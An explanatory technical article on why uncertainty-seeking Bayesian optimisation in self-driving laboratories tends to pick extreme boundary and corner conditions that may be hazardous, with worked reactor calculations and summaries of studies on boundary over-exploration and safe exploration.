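# Why uncertainty-seeking experiment selection drifts toward extreme and hazardous conditions

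## How an optimiser chooses the next experiment, and the argument that it seeks out danger

Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding the best setting of a system when each test is expensive and nobody knows the formula that connects settings to results. A chemist might use it to find the temperature with the highest yield, or a clinician to find the right strength of an electrical stimulus. The method fits a statistical model to the few results so far and uses it to choose the next test. In a self-driving laboratory, automated equipment prepares and measures a sample, then sends the result to an algorithm that chooses the next experiment.

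Most forms of the method favour settings where the model's predictions are uncertain, because a poorly understood setting may turn out better than anything tried so far. Predictions are typically most uncertain at the limits of the permitted range, which in a laboratory may be the hottest or most concentrated conditions the equipment can produce. An optimiser working as intended could therefore choose the most dangerous settings available for its early experiments. This argument depends on several claims, any of which could be wrong.

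### The loop and the model

Garnett (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization*, describes the procedure as a loop. A rule takes the data so far and returns a new setting, the experimenter tests it and adds the result to the data, and the loop repeats until the budget runs out. Grid search and random search also fit this description, although their rules ignore the data. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, give the steps for a materials laboratory. The laboratory runs a few initial experiments, and the software fits a model to the results, scores the candidate conditions and picks the one with the highest score. The laboratory then runs that experiment, and the software adds the result and refits the model.

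The candidates together form the design space, which is usually a box with a lower and an upper limit on each setting. An edge is any place where at least one setting is at one of its limits, and a corner is where all of them are. A box with three settings has eight corners, and a box with ten has 1,024.

The usual model is a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted result and a standard deviation for every untested setting. The user specifies a prior mean and variance, which describe the expected result and its uncertainty before any test, and a kernel, which sets how strongly the results at two settings are correlated. The kernel's lengthscale is the distance over which that correlation fades. The shorter the lengthscale, the more sharply the modelled yield can change within a few degrees.

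After some tests, the model has a posterior mean μ(x) and a posterior standard deviation σ(x) at each setting x. With a prior mean of zero and noiseless measurements, they are

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)

Here y is the list of results, K is the table of kernel values between every pair of tested settings, and k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each tested setting. The mean is a weighted sum of the results. The variance is its prior value, k(x, x), minus the reduction due to the existing tests. Noisy measurements require adding the noise variance to the diagonal of K.

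Only the first formula contains the results y. For a fixed kernel, the uncertainty therefore depends only on where the tests were. Krause, Singh and Guestrin (2008) point out in *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes* that a rule based on variance alone could therefore plan every measurement before taking the first.

### The score, and why it rewards uncertainty

The function that the optimiser maximises to pick the next experiment is the acquisition function. The simplest to analyse is the upper confidence bound, or UCB:

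UCB(x) = μ(x) + β σ(x)

The number β is the exploration weight, and the term β σ(x) is the exploration bonus. According to Garnett, UCB was the first rule that Harold Kushner discussed in his 1962 paper, one of the founding works of the field. Studies that minimise a quantity choose the setting with the lowest μ(x) − β σ(x), so greater uncertainty still makes a setting more likely to be chosen.

Three other acquisition functions are common:

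- Expected improvement is the average amount by which the result at x would beat the best result so far, with any shortfall counted as zero.
- Probability of improvement is the chance that the result at x would beat the best so far by any amount.
- Thompson sampling draws one whole curve at random from the posterior and tests the setting where that curve is highest.

Expected improvement, probability of improvement and Thompson sampling have no separate bonus term for uncertainty, but all three depend on it. Expected improvement rises with both the mean and the standard deviation, as *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) notes. Probability of improvement rises with the standard deviation wherever the predicted result is below the best so far. It is less clear whether Thompson sampling favours the edges. *How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization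 Need?* (2026) argues that it does not, because the highest point of a randomly drawn function is typically in the interior. That cannot hold for every kernel, because when the lengthscale is long compared with the box, the drawn function is close to a tilted plane, which is highest at the edge.

Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, explain why UCB rewards uncertainty as well as high predictions. A purely greedy rule, which tests wherever μ(x) is highest, settles too early and tends to stay at a poor local optimum, because it never tests settings whose predictions are mediocre only for lack of data. A rule that tests wherever σ(x) is highest maps the whole design space well, but it uses tests on regions that earlier results have already shown to be bad. UCB combines the two rules, and Srinivas and colleagues proved that, with suitable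 weights and several common kernels, its average regret per experiment shrinks towards zero with high probability. Regret is the gap between the best achievable result and the result from the chosen setting.

So removing the bonus would make the search worse. But regret includes only the shortfall in the measured result, so two runs with the same low yield have the same regret even if one of them also cracks the vessel.

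### A reactor with one setting

A small example will serve for the calculations to come. A chemist may run a reactor at any temperature from 20 to 120 °C and has tested it at 45, 70 and 95 °C. The tests are 25 °C apart, with another 25 °C between the outer tests and the limits. The yields were −0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 in standard units, where 0 is the yield that the chemist expected beforehand and 1 is one prior standard deviation above it. The model is a Gaussian process with prior mean 0, prior variance 1 and no measurement noise. Its kernel is the squared-exponential one,

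k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

with a lengthscale ℓ of 20 °C.

A greedy rule would keep testing near 70 °C. With an uncertainty bonus, the rule would also consider temperatures between and beyond those already tested, up to 120 °C. If the mixture decomposed violently at 115 °C, the three yields, the prior and the kernel would still be the same as for a harmless mixture, so the optimiser would propose the same next experiment.

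### The argument in four links

The claim that uncertainty-seeking selection leads to danger breaks into four links, each of which somebody can test.

1. **Uncertainty is largest at the edges.** When the tests lie scattered over the design space, σ(x) is higher at the limits than inside. Anyone with the model can check this by computing σ(x).
2. **The bonus decides the choice.** A large σ(x) matters only if β σ(x) outweighs the differences in μ(x). At 120 °C the bonus has to make up for the good yields near 70 °C. Comparing the choice with and without the bonus settles the matter.
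3. **The edges are physically extreme.** The model has coordinates and no physics. An upper limit of 120 °C may be far beyond normal operation or comfortably inside it, and the limits on a ratio of two solvents may be equally mild at both ends. The answer depends on how people drew the box.
4. **The extremes are hazardous, and nothing in the score reflects it.** In the reactor, μ(x) is a prediction of yield and σ(x) is uncertainty about yield. Neither contains pressure, toxic gas or damage, unless the harm happens to lower the yield or somebody adds a safety constraint.

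If a laboratory sets its search box entirely within safe conditions, experiments at the edge waste at most time and materials. Bånkestad and Sjölund (2026), in *Understanding Hidden Spatial Preferences in Bayesian Optimization*, argue that the preference for the boundary is neither good nor bad in itself, since it helps when the best setting lies there. They object that users choose how much to explore by setting the exploration weight, but the preference for where to explore comes from the Gaussian process without users having chosen it.

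The inherited preference can be strong. In their simulated problem with three settings and an exploration weight of 4, the regions near the corners made up 2.5% of the design space but received 60% of the first five evaluations after the initial design, while the interior, 35% of the space, received 2%. At a weight of 1, the rule was nearly greedy and the spatial preference hardly mattered. These results strongly support the first two links, at least for high exploration weights, but a simulated function has no physical extremes or hazards.

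Practitioners already know that the plain score does not fully account for hazards. Wakabayashi and Otsuka list unsafe operation, along with peeling films and shorted devices, among the ways a proposed condition can fail, and they recommend acquisition functions that account for failures and constraints.

### Where the concern comes from

The observation about edges is older than its use in optimisation. *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes* (Bånkestad, Jarl and Sjölund, 2026) traces the boundary effect back to geostatistics, the branch of statistics that deals with quantities that vary from place to place, such as ore grades or soil pollution. Its standard interpolation method, kriging, is closely related to Gaussian process prediction. *Spatial Sampling* (Delmelle, 2012) explains that a common aim in the field is to place samples to minimise the variance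 of the kriged map.

Krause and colleagues encountered the effect while choosing where to put sensors. On temperature data from a laboratory in Berkeley, a rule that added each new sensor at the most uncertain location placed the sensors along the boundary of the space. A sensor is informative about the area around it, and part of the area around a boundary sensor lies outside the region of interest. Krause and colleagues credit Ramakrishnan and colleagues with noticing the problem in 2005.

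In optimisation, the name "boundary over-exploration" goes back to Siivola, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Correcting boundary over-exploration deficiencies in Bayesian optimization with virtual derivative sign observations*. They described it as a tendency of most acquisition functions and said nobody had studied it systematically. In 2026, *How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?* called the issue well documented, but Bånkestad, Jarl and Sjölund found in the same year that researchers seldom isolate it when developing or benchmarking acquisition functions.

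These objections are mostly about waste, since tests at the edge would have been more useful elsewhere. The concern about danger comes from a different source, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), which discusses learning agents in general and includes robot helicopters and industrial control systems among its examples. The paper observes that common exploration methods either act at random or are optimistic about untried actions, and so make no attempt to avoid dangerous situations. UCB is optimistic in this sense because it scores each setting by a value near the top of its plausible range.

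They added that a coherent exploration strategy may do more harm than a random one. Bånkestad and Sjölund's figures illustrate this. The optimiser put 60% of its tests near the corners, whereas uniform random search would have put about 2.5% there.

Amodei and colleagues also considered the obvious solution of hard-coding a ban on catastrophic behaviour. They thought this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance. A reactor with one temperature setting may meet that condition, because lowering the maximum temperature would be enough. Safe limits are harder to set when many settings interact, which is one reason to use algorithms that learn those limits.

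### A different fault: trusting a wrong prediction

An optimiser can also choose an extreme setting because its prediction there is wrong. Amodei and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, robustness to distributional change, in which a system performs badly under conditions unlike its training data but still assigns high confidence to its outputs. One of their examples is an agent that overloads a power grid because it wrongly estimates, with high confidence, that a region is short of power.

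In the reactor, the equivalent would be a model that extends a rising trend to 120 °C and predicts a high yield there with a small standard deviation. The optimiser would go to 120 °C because μ(x) is falsely high. With the bonus, the optimiser may choose 120 °C even when the prediction is reasonable and the standard deviation is an accurate measure of uncertainty, because the standard deviation there is large. Better predictions would correct the false trend but would not remove the effect of the bonus.

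Both causes can act together. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* proves that, with a Bayesian linear model, any acquisition function that increases with the mean and the standard deviation has its maximum on the boundary. Moving outward in a direction where the model predicts improvement raises both. To separate the causes in a UCB run, one can set the exploration weight to zero and recompute the choice. If the optimiser still proposes the edge, the prediction alone is enough to send it there; otherwise, the bonus was responsible. The causes are fairly well separated in the reactor model because its prediction falls back towards the prior mean of 0 beyond 95 °C, so a proposal to run at 120 °C would have to come from the bonus.

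## Why model uncertainty is greatest at the edges of the design space

The first step in the argument is that model uncertainty is greatest at the edges of the design space, which follows largely from arithmetic. The calculation also shows why the edges are so uncertain and when they are not.

### What goes into the variance

If the measurement noise has variance s², the posterior variance at a setting x is

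σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Most commonly used kernels are stationary, meaning that the correlation between two settings depends only on the displacement between them. For these kernels the first term, the prior variance, is the same everywhere, so the model starts out equally uncertain about the centre and the corners. Any greater uncertainty at the edges must come from the second term, the reduction in variance due to the tests.

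A single test at x₁ reduces the variance at x by k(x, x₁)² / (k(x₁, x₁) + s²). Bånkestad and colleagues point out that this reduction depends on the distance between x and x₁, measured in lengthscales, but not on how close x is to the boundary. One test 12.5 °C away reduces the variance by the same amount at the end of the range as in the middle.

With several tests, the inverse matrix accounts for the overlap in the information they provide. In the reactor example, the tests at 70 °C and 95 °C would each remove 0.68 of the prior variance at 82.5 °C on their own. Because of the overlap, together they remove 0.93, which is less than the sum of the two.

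With a fixed kernel, the measured results do not affect σ, so a test at 110 °C that almost burst the vessel would lower σ at 120 °C by exactly as much as an uneventful test at the same temperature.

### Missing neighbours

The optimiser may not test beyond the box, so a setting on the limit can have tests only on its inner side, while a setting in the middle can have them on every side. Bånkestad and colleagues describe this as truncation of the correlation neighbourhood, the region around a setting in which a test would give the model information about that setting. The boundary cuts off part of this region, so on average fewer informative tests fall within it.

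The reactor, with tests at 45, 70 and 95 °C and a lengthscale of 20 °C, shows the size of the effect.

| Temperature | Distance to nearest test | σ from the nearest test alone | Share of variance removed by all three | σ from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82.5 °C | 12.5 °C | 0.57 | 0.944 | 0.24 |
| 107.5 °C | 12.5 °C | 0.57 | 0.739 | 0.51 |
| 120 °C | 25 °C | 0.89 | 0.251 | 0.87 |

The temperatures 82.5 and 107.5 °C are equally far from their nearest test, and that test alone would leave the standard deviation, σ, at 0.57 for both. At 82.5 °C there is another test just as close on the other side, and σ falls to 0.24. At 107.5 °C the other two tests are farther away on the same side as the nearest one, and σ falls only to 0.51. Having tests on just one side therefore more than doubles σ. The upper limit of 120 °C also has tests on just one side and is twice as far from the nearest test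 as 107.5 °C is, so σ there is 0.87, close to the prior value of 1. The tests are symmetrical about 70 °C, so σ is the same at the lower limit of 20 °C.

A point at a corner of the design space has neighbours on only one side along every axis. According to Jarl, Scragg and Bånkestad (2026) in *Correcting Boundary Bias and Observation Independence in Bayesian Experimental Design*, near a corner of a box with D settings, only about 1/2ᴰ of a symmetric neighbourhood lies inside the box. That is a quarter with two settings and one sixty-fourth with six. In the middle of a face, about half of the neighbourhood lies inside, however many settings there are.

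Suppose the chemist adds a second setting, such as concentration, with three levels spaced in the same way relative to its lengthscale, and tests all nine combinations. With this kernel and a full grid of noiseless tests, the share of variance removed at any point is the product of the shares for each setting alone. Midway between tests in both settings, the tests remove 0.944 × 0.944 = 0.89 of the variance, and σ is 0.33. In the middle of an edge, σ is 0.87, as before. At the corner with the hottest, most concentrated mixture, the tests remove only 0.251 × 0.251 = 0.06 of the variance, and σ is 0.97, compared with 1 before any tests.

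*How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?* argues that when the lengthscale is short compared with the box, testing one corner lowers the variance only within about one lengthscale of it, so the other corners stay as uncertain as before. The paper shows three runs on a grid with three settings, each starting from one random test and using expected improvement. The search went first to the corners farthest from the initial test, although the best combination of settings was well inside the box and the model had the correct kernel. A reactor with one setting needs only two tests to cover both ends of its range, but a box with ten settings has 1,024 corners, more than many laboratories could test.

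### An effect of the box, not of the physics

The formula contains coordinates, so the boundary is wherever the coordinate range ends. In one of the simulated tasks that Bånkestad and Sjölund used, a robot pushes an object towards a goal, and one of the four settings is the orientation of the pusher, from 0 to 2π. The two ends of that range are the same physical pose, but the model treated them as opposite limits with nothing beyond, and the default rule placed many evaluations on the boundaries of the design space. The pose at 0 radians is not physically extreme, and uncertainty is high there only because the coordinate range starts and ends at that angle.

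On the surface of a sphere, which has no boundary, Jarl and colleagues found that testing wherever the variance was highest gave nearly the same results as farthest-point sampling, which always picks the candidate farthest from all earlier tests. Both reconstructed the unknown functions better than a Sobol design, a fixed sequence of evenly spread points. On a cube, the variance rule still performed much like farthest-point sampling, but on four functions it did worse than the Sobol design, by 1.8 to 12.6 percentage points on their measure of accumulated error. They attribute the reversal to the boundary, but the unknown functions also differed between the sphere and the cube, so the comparison alone does not prove it. Bånkestad and colleagues offer a more direct test. They altered the kernel to fill in the missing neighbourhood with mirror images, which moved the selections away from the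 boundary.

### When the edge is not the most uncertain place

An interior setting can be more uncertain than the edge if the gap around it is large enough. Krause and colleagues found such a case in the Berkeley laboratory, where two central areas without sensors had a higher variance than their surroundings. But the gap has to be wide. If the chemist had skipped the test at 70 °C, leaving a gap of 50 °C in the middle of the range, σ would be 0.77 at 70 °C and 0.89 at 120 °C. The gap would have to be about 60 °C wide for its midpoint to be as uncertain as a limit 25 °C from the nearest test.

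Including the edges in the initial design can also remove the effect. With noiseless tests at 20, 70 and 120 °C, σ is zero at both limits and highest between the tests. This is easy with one or two settings, but with many it means deliberately testing the corners, which doesn't help if the corners are the dangerous conditions.

The lengthscale affects how much more uncertain the model is at the edge than between tests. With a lengthscale of 5 °C, well below the spacing of the tests, σ is close to its prior value at almost every untested temperature: 0.998 at 82.5 °C and 1.000 at the 120 °C limit. A rule based only on σ would still select the limit, but if the rule also included predicted yield, the slightest difference in yield would outweigh the difference in σ. With a lengthscale of 40 °C, σ is 0.04 at 82.5 °C and 0.35 at the limit. Both values are lower than with the original lengthscale,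 but the limit is now about ten times as uncertain as the point between the tests, up from less than four times.

Results can influence the variance only through the lengthscale. Most software re-estimates the lengthscale from the data after each test, so smooth-looking yields would lengthen it and lower σ everywhere. Jarl and colleagues note that this adjustment is global. One lengthscale applies to the whole range, so refitting cannot raise the uncertainty where the yield changes sharply and leave it low elsewhere. Refitting also does not supply the neighbours that an edge setting lacks.

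### A diagnostic without an objective function

Three tests in one reactor could be a special case. Bånkestad and colleagues looked for the same pattern across many random designs. They did not need an objective function to generate results, because the variance does not depend on them.

In each trial they scattered 50 tests at random in a box where each setting ran from 0 to 1. They computed the posterior under a Matérn-5/2 kernel, a common choice that assumes a less smooth function than the squared-exponential kernel does. Then they found the candidate with the highest acquisition score and recorded its boundary distance, which is the distance to the nearest face (0 on the boundary, 0.5 at the centre). They did this for 1,000 random designs in each of two, three, four and six dimensions, and they call the distribution of these distances the selection profile. The main runs used lengthscales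 from 0.20 in two dimensions to 0.55 in six, in each case a little above the typical distance between neighbouring tests.

They found that averaging the acquisition score at each distance from the boundary was misleading. The averages were almost flat, even where the highest score kept occurring at one particular distance. An optimiser runs only the experiment with the highest score, so the typical score at a given distance hardly matters. If scores vary more from place to place at one distance than at another, that distance will have the highest score more often, even if the averages are the same.

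Variance maximisation scores each setting x by the model's variance there, σ²(x), so it makes the same choice as UCB's exploration bonus would on its own. In a comparison of three acquisition functions, it chose points on the boundary for every number of dimensions and every lengthscale tested. In two dimensions, where the exact positions were also mapped, it chose the corners.

Integrated variance reduction scores a setting by how much a test there would lower the variance over the whole design space. For a set of target points spread across the space, the score is

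Σⱼ cⱼ² / (σ²(x) + s²)

where cⱼ is the posterior covariance between x and target j. A setting at the edge does badly on both parts of the fraction. Its own high variance enlarges the denominator, and the covariances in the numerator are small because much of its neighbourhood lies outside the box. The maximum moves to a shell just inside the boundary, which in two dimensions looks like a square frame.

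Expected predictive information gain is the average information that a test at x would provide about the result at each target. If ρⱼ is the posterior correlation between the measurements at x and at target j, that target contributes −½ log(1 − ρⱼ²). This function rises steeply as ρⱼ² approaches 1, so a target contributes much only if it is highly correlated with x. An interior setting can have such targets in all directions, and the maximum lies on a shell deeper inside the box. In six dimensions the profiles of the two integrated criteria almost coincide, because correlations are small and each target's contribution is then close to ρⱼ²/2, which makes the two scores nearly proportional.

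The model's uncertainty is highest at the edge of the design space, but a test there does comparatively little to reduce uncertainty elsewhere. Variance maximisation does not account for this limited benefit, and neither does UCB, because its bonus depends only on the uncertainty at the candidate point x.

Bånkestad and colleagues checked whether their findings depended on two artificial conditions, fixed kernels and randomly scattered tests. When they fitted the kernels to data from three test functions, in two, three and four dimensions, the first choices after the initial design followed the same profiles. Because random scatter leaves gaps that might affect where the next test is placed, they also tried 10,000 evenly spread designs of 5, 10 or 25 tests in two dimensions. Variance maximisation chose a point within 0.05 of the boundary every time, although adding the predicted result, as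 UCB does, weakened the pull towards the boundary.

### How much of this is only volume

Most of a high-dimensional box lies near its surface, so a rule with no preference at all would also choose many points near the edge. A uniformly random point falls within a distance t of the boundary with probability

1 − (1 − 2t)ᴰ

For t = 0.05, this probability is 19% with two settings, 27% with three, 47% with six and 88% with twenty. A laboratory that varied twenty settings at random would have at least one within 5% of its limit in nearly nine experiments out of ten. How often an optimiser tests near the edge therefore means little unless it is compared with the rate expected from random selection.

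Bånkestad and colleagues built the baseline into their diagnostic. They put the same number of candidates at each depth, so that no depth could win by numbers alone, and then weighted the outcomes by the volume at that depth to make them comparable with uniform sampling. Variance maximisation still chose the boundary far more often than the baseline. Integrated variance reduction did not: in two dimensions 15% of its choices were within 0.05 of the boundary, against a baseline of 16%, and in higher dimensions almost none were. (The baseline is 16% and not 19% because the candidates started at a depth of 0.01.)

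Jarl and colleagues found that, over whole sequences of tests, 56–58% of the points chosen by the variance rule in two dimensions were within 0.05 of a face, compared with 84–99% in three dimensions. For the Sobol design, the shares were 20% and 27%, which is what volume alone would predict. The variance rule's share is probably lower in two dimensions because a square has little boundary, and once there are tests along it, the most uncertain places are inside.

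Volume cannot explain a preference for corners, because the volume near corners shrinks as the number of settings grows. The part of the box where every setting is within 0.05 of a limit is 1% with two settings, 0.1% with three and one millionth with six. In Bånkestad and Sjölund's simulations at an exploration weight of 4, the corner regions shrank from 4% of the space in two dimensions to 1.8% in four, while their share of the early evaluations rose from 55% to 72%. With many settings, a random search usually picks points where at least one setting is near its limit but almost never points where all of them are, whereas the variance rule selects those points.

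### Linear models, whose uncertainty has no ceiling

With a stationary kernel, σ never exceeds its prior value, which is 1 for the reactor, however far a setting is from the data. In a linear model, σ can grow without limit as settings get farther from the data.

Bayesian linear regression assumes that the result is a weighted sum of the settings plus noise. After tests at x₁, …, xₙ, the standard deviation of its prediction at x is proportional to

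√(xᵀ V⁻¹ x), where V = λI + Σᵢ xᵢ xᵢᵀ

λ reflects how tightly the prior holds the coefficients near zero. The matrix V records how far, and in which directions, the tests have spread. In directions where they have spread widely, V is large and its inverse is small, so the uncertainty grows slowly. LinUCB, the version of UCB for linear models, multiplies this square root by an exploration weight to get its bonus, so doubling x doubles the bonus.

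With an intercept and a very weak prior, the expression for a single setting t becomes

√(1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σᵢ (tᵢ − t̄)²)

where t̄ is the average of the tested settings. For the reactor, t̄ is 70 °C and the sum of squares is 1,250. In multiples of the noise standard deviation, the uncertainty is 0.58 at 70 °C, 0.68 at 82.5 °C, 1.21 at 107.5 °C and 1.53 at 120 °C. It depends on distance from the centre of the data and not on distance from the nearest test, so 95 °C, which the chemist has tested, comes out more uncertain (0.91) than 82.5 °C, which the chemist has not.

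With a linear model, the uncertainty over a box of possible settings always has a maximum at a corner, because √(xᵀV⁻¹x) is convex, or bowl-shaped. More data can move the point of greatest uncertainty from one corner to another but, unlike with a Gaussian process, cannot move it inward once the edges are well tested. LinUCB adds the predicted result to a weighted uncertainty bonus. Because the prediction is linear, the sum is still convex and has a maximum at a corner, whatever the exploration weight. This is no longer guaranteed if the model also includes squares or products of the settings. When LinUCB chooses from a finite list instead of a box, the bonus favours items whose features are unusual compared with those of earlier items.

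If the relationship really is linear, the corners of the design space are the most informative places to test. Two tests at 20 and 120 °C, for example, estimate the slope of a straight line with a quarter of the variance of two tests at 45 and 95 °C. A remedy that steers the optimiser away from the corners therefore makes the linear model's estimates less precise. For a Gaussian process with a short lengthscale, the same remedy often reduces the number of experiments needed.

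### Without limits

All of this assumes that the design space is bounded. Chen and Fuge (2020), in *Adaptive Expansion Bayesian Optimization for Unbounded Global Optimization*, considered the unbounded case, which arises when nobody knows a range that is sure to contain the best setting. They observe that the acquisition function can then have its supremum at infinity, where the uncertainty is greatest. A supremum is the smallest value that a function never exceeds, and the function may approach it without reaching it. In the reactor model, σ is 0.87 at 120 °C, 0.99 at 135 °C and indistinguishable from 1 at 170 °C. A rule based on σ alone would always score a hotter setting slightly higher, so it would have no best choice. With the linear model, the bonus would grow without limit.

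Letting the search region expand gradually does not solve the problem. Chen and Fuge explain that in a fixed box, the optimiser eventually finishes exploring the uncertain regions and returns to the promising ones. If the box keeps growing, it keeps adding uncertain settings, and the optimiser may never return. Distant tests are also less useful because there are no nearby data to combine them with. Chen and Fuge's method restricts the search to settings whose variance is below a threshold.

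All equipment has physical limits, but the design space stops short of them, and uncertainty peaks where it stops. A chemist who raises the maximum temperature from 120 to 170 °C to avoid missing the best yield also moves the most uncertain setting from 120 to 170 °C.

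## When the exploration bonus decides the choice

UCB selects an uncertain point at the edge of the design space only if the exploration bonus there outweighs its worse predicted result. This depends on the exploration weight and on how strongly the results so far favour one part of the space.

### The reactor's next experiment

The reactor's yields were −0.8 at 45 °C, 0.9 at 70 °C and 0.5 at 95 °C. From these, the model predicts the highest yield, 1.04, at about 77 °C, so a greedy rule would test there next. With an exploration bonus, the choice depends on the bonus's weight.

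| Temperature | Predicted yield μ | σ | UCB, weight 1 | UCB, weight 2 | UCB, weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | −0.65 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 1.08 | 2.81 |
| 80 °C | 1.01 | 0.22 | 1.23 | 1.45 | 1.89 |
| 82.5 °C | 0.96 | 0.24 | 1.20 | 1.44 | 1.91 |
| 120 °C | −0.03 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 1.70 | 3.43 |

At a weight of 2, the optimiser chooses 120 °C, the upper limit, which scores 1.70 against 1.44 at 82.5 °C. Its predicted yield is 0.99 lower than at 82.5 °C but its standard deviation is 0.63 higher, so it scores higher once the weight exceeds 0.99/0.63, or 1.57. It scores higher than 80 °C, which is close to the best interior choice, only when the weight exceeds 1.61. Below a weight of about 1.6, the next experiment stays inside the range.

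The exploration bonus pushes the optimiser equally towards both temperature limits, because 20 °C is just as uncertain as 120 °C. The optimiser chooses 120 °C because yields were worse on the cold side, which lowers the prediction at 20 °C to −0.65.

A weight slightly below 1.6 only delays the test at the upper limit, 120 °C. At 1.5, the optimiser tests 80 °C first. If the yield there matches the prediction, little uncertainty remains nearby, and the best interior score falls from 1.34 to about 1.06. The score at 120 °C falls only from 1.27 to 1.13, so the optimiser tests the limit next. At a weight of 1, as long as the results match the predictions, the limit scores at most 0.84. That is less than the predicted yield at 77 °C, so the optimiser does not test the limit.

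With the exploration bonus weighted at 2, the optimiser moves to an interior temperature after one test at 120 °C, provided that test gives the predicted yield. The best interior score is then 1.40, compared with 1.08 at the cold limit of 20 °C. The weight would have to be about 2.5 for the optimiser to test the cold limit as well.

These thresholds depend on the yields. If all three had been 0, the model would predict 0 everywhere, and any weight above zero would send the optimiser to a limit. A real search starts close to this case, when the few results available give little information about where the good settings are.

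### A weight that grows, and what the guarantee covers

In GP-UCB, the version of UCB that Srinivas and colleagues analysed, the weight increases as the search goes on. Srinivas and colleagues write it as √βₜ, where t is the number of the round. For a list of N possible settings they use

βₜ = 2 log(N t² π² / 6δ)

where δ is the probability of failure that the user accepts. If the chemist allows every whole degree from 20 to 120 °C, N is 101. With δ = 0.1, the weight is 3.9 in the first round, 4.9 in the tenth and 5.8 in the hundredth, all far above 1.6. In their own simulations, Srinivas and colleagues got better results after dividing βₜ by 5, which divides the weight by 2.2. Even then it would start at 1.7, and the reactor's next experiment would still be at 120 °C.

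The formula also gives larger weights when there are more conditions to choose from. If each setting has 101 levels, the first weight is 5.8 with three settings and 7.8 with six.

The weight has to be this large for the proof to work. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true result at every setting, in every round, lies within √βₜ σ(x) of the prediction. The best setting then has a score at least as high as its true result, and the chosen setting has a score at least as high as that. It follows that the chosen setting falls short of the best by at most 2√βₜ σ(x). A test can therefore disappoint badly only where the model was very uncertain, and every such test reduces the uncertainty. Adding up the shortfalls gives a bound on the total regret after T rounds:

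R_T ≤ √(C T β_T γ_T)

Here γ_T is the most information any T experiments could provide about the function, and C depends on the noise. With the squared-exponential kernel, γ_T grows no faster than a power of log T, so the regret per experiment tends to zero.

Average regret can become small even after several very bad experiments. If eight tests at corners each fall 3 units short of the best result, they add 24 to the total regret, or 0.24 per experiment after 100 experiments and 0.024 after 1,000. Regret also does not include damage. If a test destroys the vessel, the guarantee no longer applies, because it assumes that the same settings remain available in every round.

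If the measurements are noisy and no setting's result follows exactly from the others, a setting keeps some uncertainty while the optimiser tests others. The growing weight on uncertainty eventually lifts that setting's score above the rest, so over an unlimited run GP-UCB keeps returning to every temperature on the list.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a related result for reinforcement learners, which are programs that learn from rewards how to act. They call such an agent asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its performance approaches the best still achievable from its present position. Such an agent can never permanently give up on a course of action, because in some of these environments one more attempt would bring the maximum reward forever. If each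 attempt has some fixed probability of destroying the agent, however small, endless attempts make destruction certain. Assuming that the real environment does not offer near-maximal reward forever, they proved that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. They call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer bring about its own destruction.

The theorem does not apply directly to GP-UCB in a laboratory, which chooses from a fixed range of conditions and stops after perhaps fifty experiments. But Cohen and colleagues note that agents designed for sublinear regret, the type of guarantee GP-UCB has, were already known to fall into traps wherever traps exist. Their result also covers an agent based on Thompson sampling, which has no explicit bonus. So the danger in the general case comes from requiring enough exploration to rule out every missed opportunity,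 whatever formula produces it. By contrast, an agent that maximises expected reward under its own beliefs may decide at some point that further exploration is not worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable.

### One choice after 5, 10 or 25 tests

The reactor example shows that the exploration bonus can decide the choice. To measure how often this happens, Bånkestad and colleagues ran UCB for a single step, with a weight of 2, from the same evenly spread designs on which variance maximisation had always chosen the boundary. Their test function has two settings. It varies in one quarter of the square, is almost flat elsewhere, and has its highest point well inside the square. They recorded whether the next choice fell within 0.05 of the boundary.

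After 5 initial tests, 48% of UCB's choices were at the boundary. This fell to 40% after 10 tests and 15% after 25, about the same as the 16% expected from uniform random choice. The choices away from the boundary must all be due to the predictions. The function is flat over most of the square, so the predictions did little to offset the bonus. The early percentages could well be lower for a function that varies throughout.

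### What the search finds when it starts at the corners

Bånkestad and Sjölund followed whole searches on a controlled landscape, a function with several low points of identical shape. One was near a corner, one near a face and one in the interior, with another near an edge when there were three or more settings. They made one low point deeper to serve as the target, and varied which one. With three settings, each run began with 8 evenly spread tests and continued for 32 more. They compared the default rule with three alternatives that multiply the bonus by a factor depending on position, so that it favours the boundary less.

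At a weight of 4, the default rule placed 60% of its first five choices in the corners. This early preference did not depend on where the deepest point was. In every version of the problem, the rule chose corners 23 to 26 times as often as it would have by sampling the volume evenly, which indicates that the preference came from the exploration bonus and not from the results.

The preference strongly affected what the searches found. The table shows how many runs at each of three settings came close to the deepest point within the budget.

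| Location of the deepest point | Share of volume | Default rule | Three reweighted rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 2.5% | 83% | 17–33% |
| Edge, away from corners | 18% | 53% | 12–35% |
| Face, away from edges | 44% | 22% | 28–50% |
| Interior | 35% | 19% | 50–69% |

Each percentage comes from at most 25 runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the difference between corner and interior is too large for chance to explain. A laboratory that uses the default rule while knowing nothing about where the best setting is is betting on the corners, even though most of the search space is elsewhere.

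Even when the target was near a corner, the default rule was slow to exploit this. It entered the right region early but tested the exact corner, where the result was worse than at the nearby low point, and then tested other corners before returning to refine the best one. With three and four settings, its early regret was higher than that of the reweighted rules, although it finished ahead. For a laboratory with hazardous corners, this sequence is worse than a single excursion because the optimiser visits several extremes before following up on the results from any of them.

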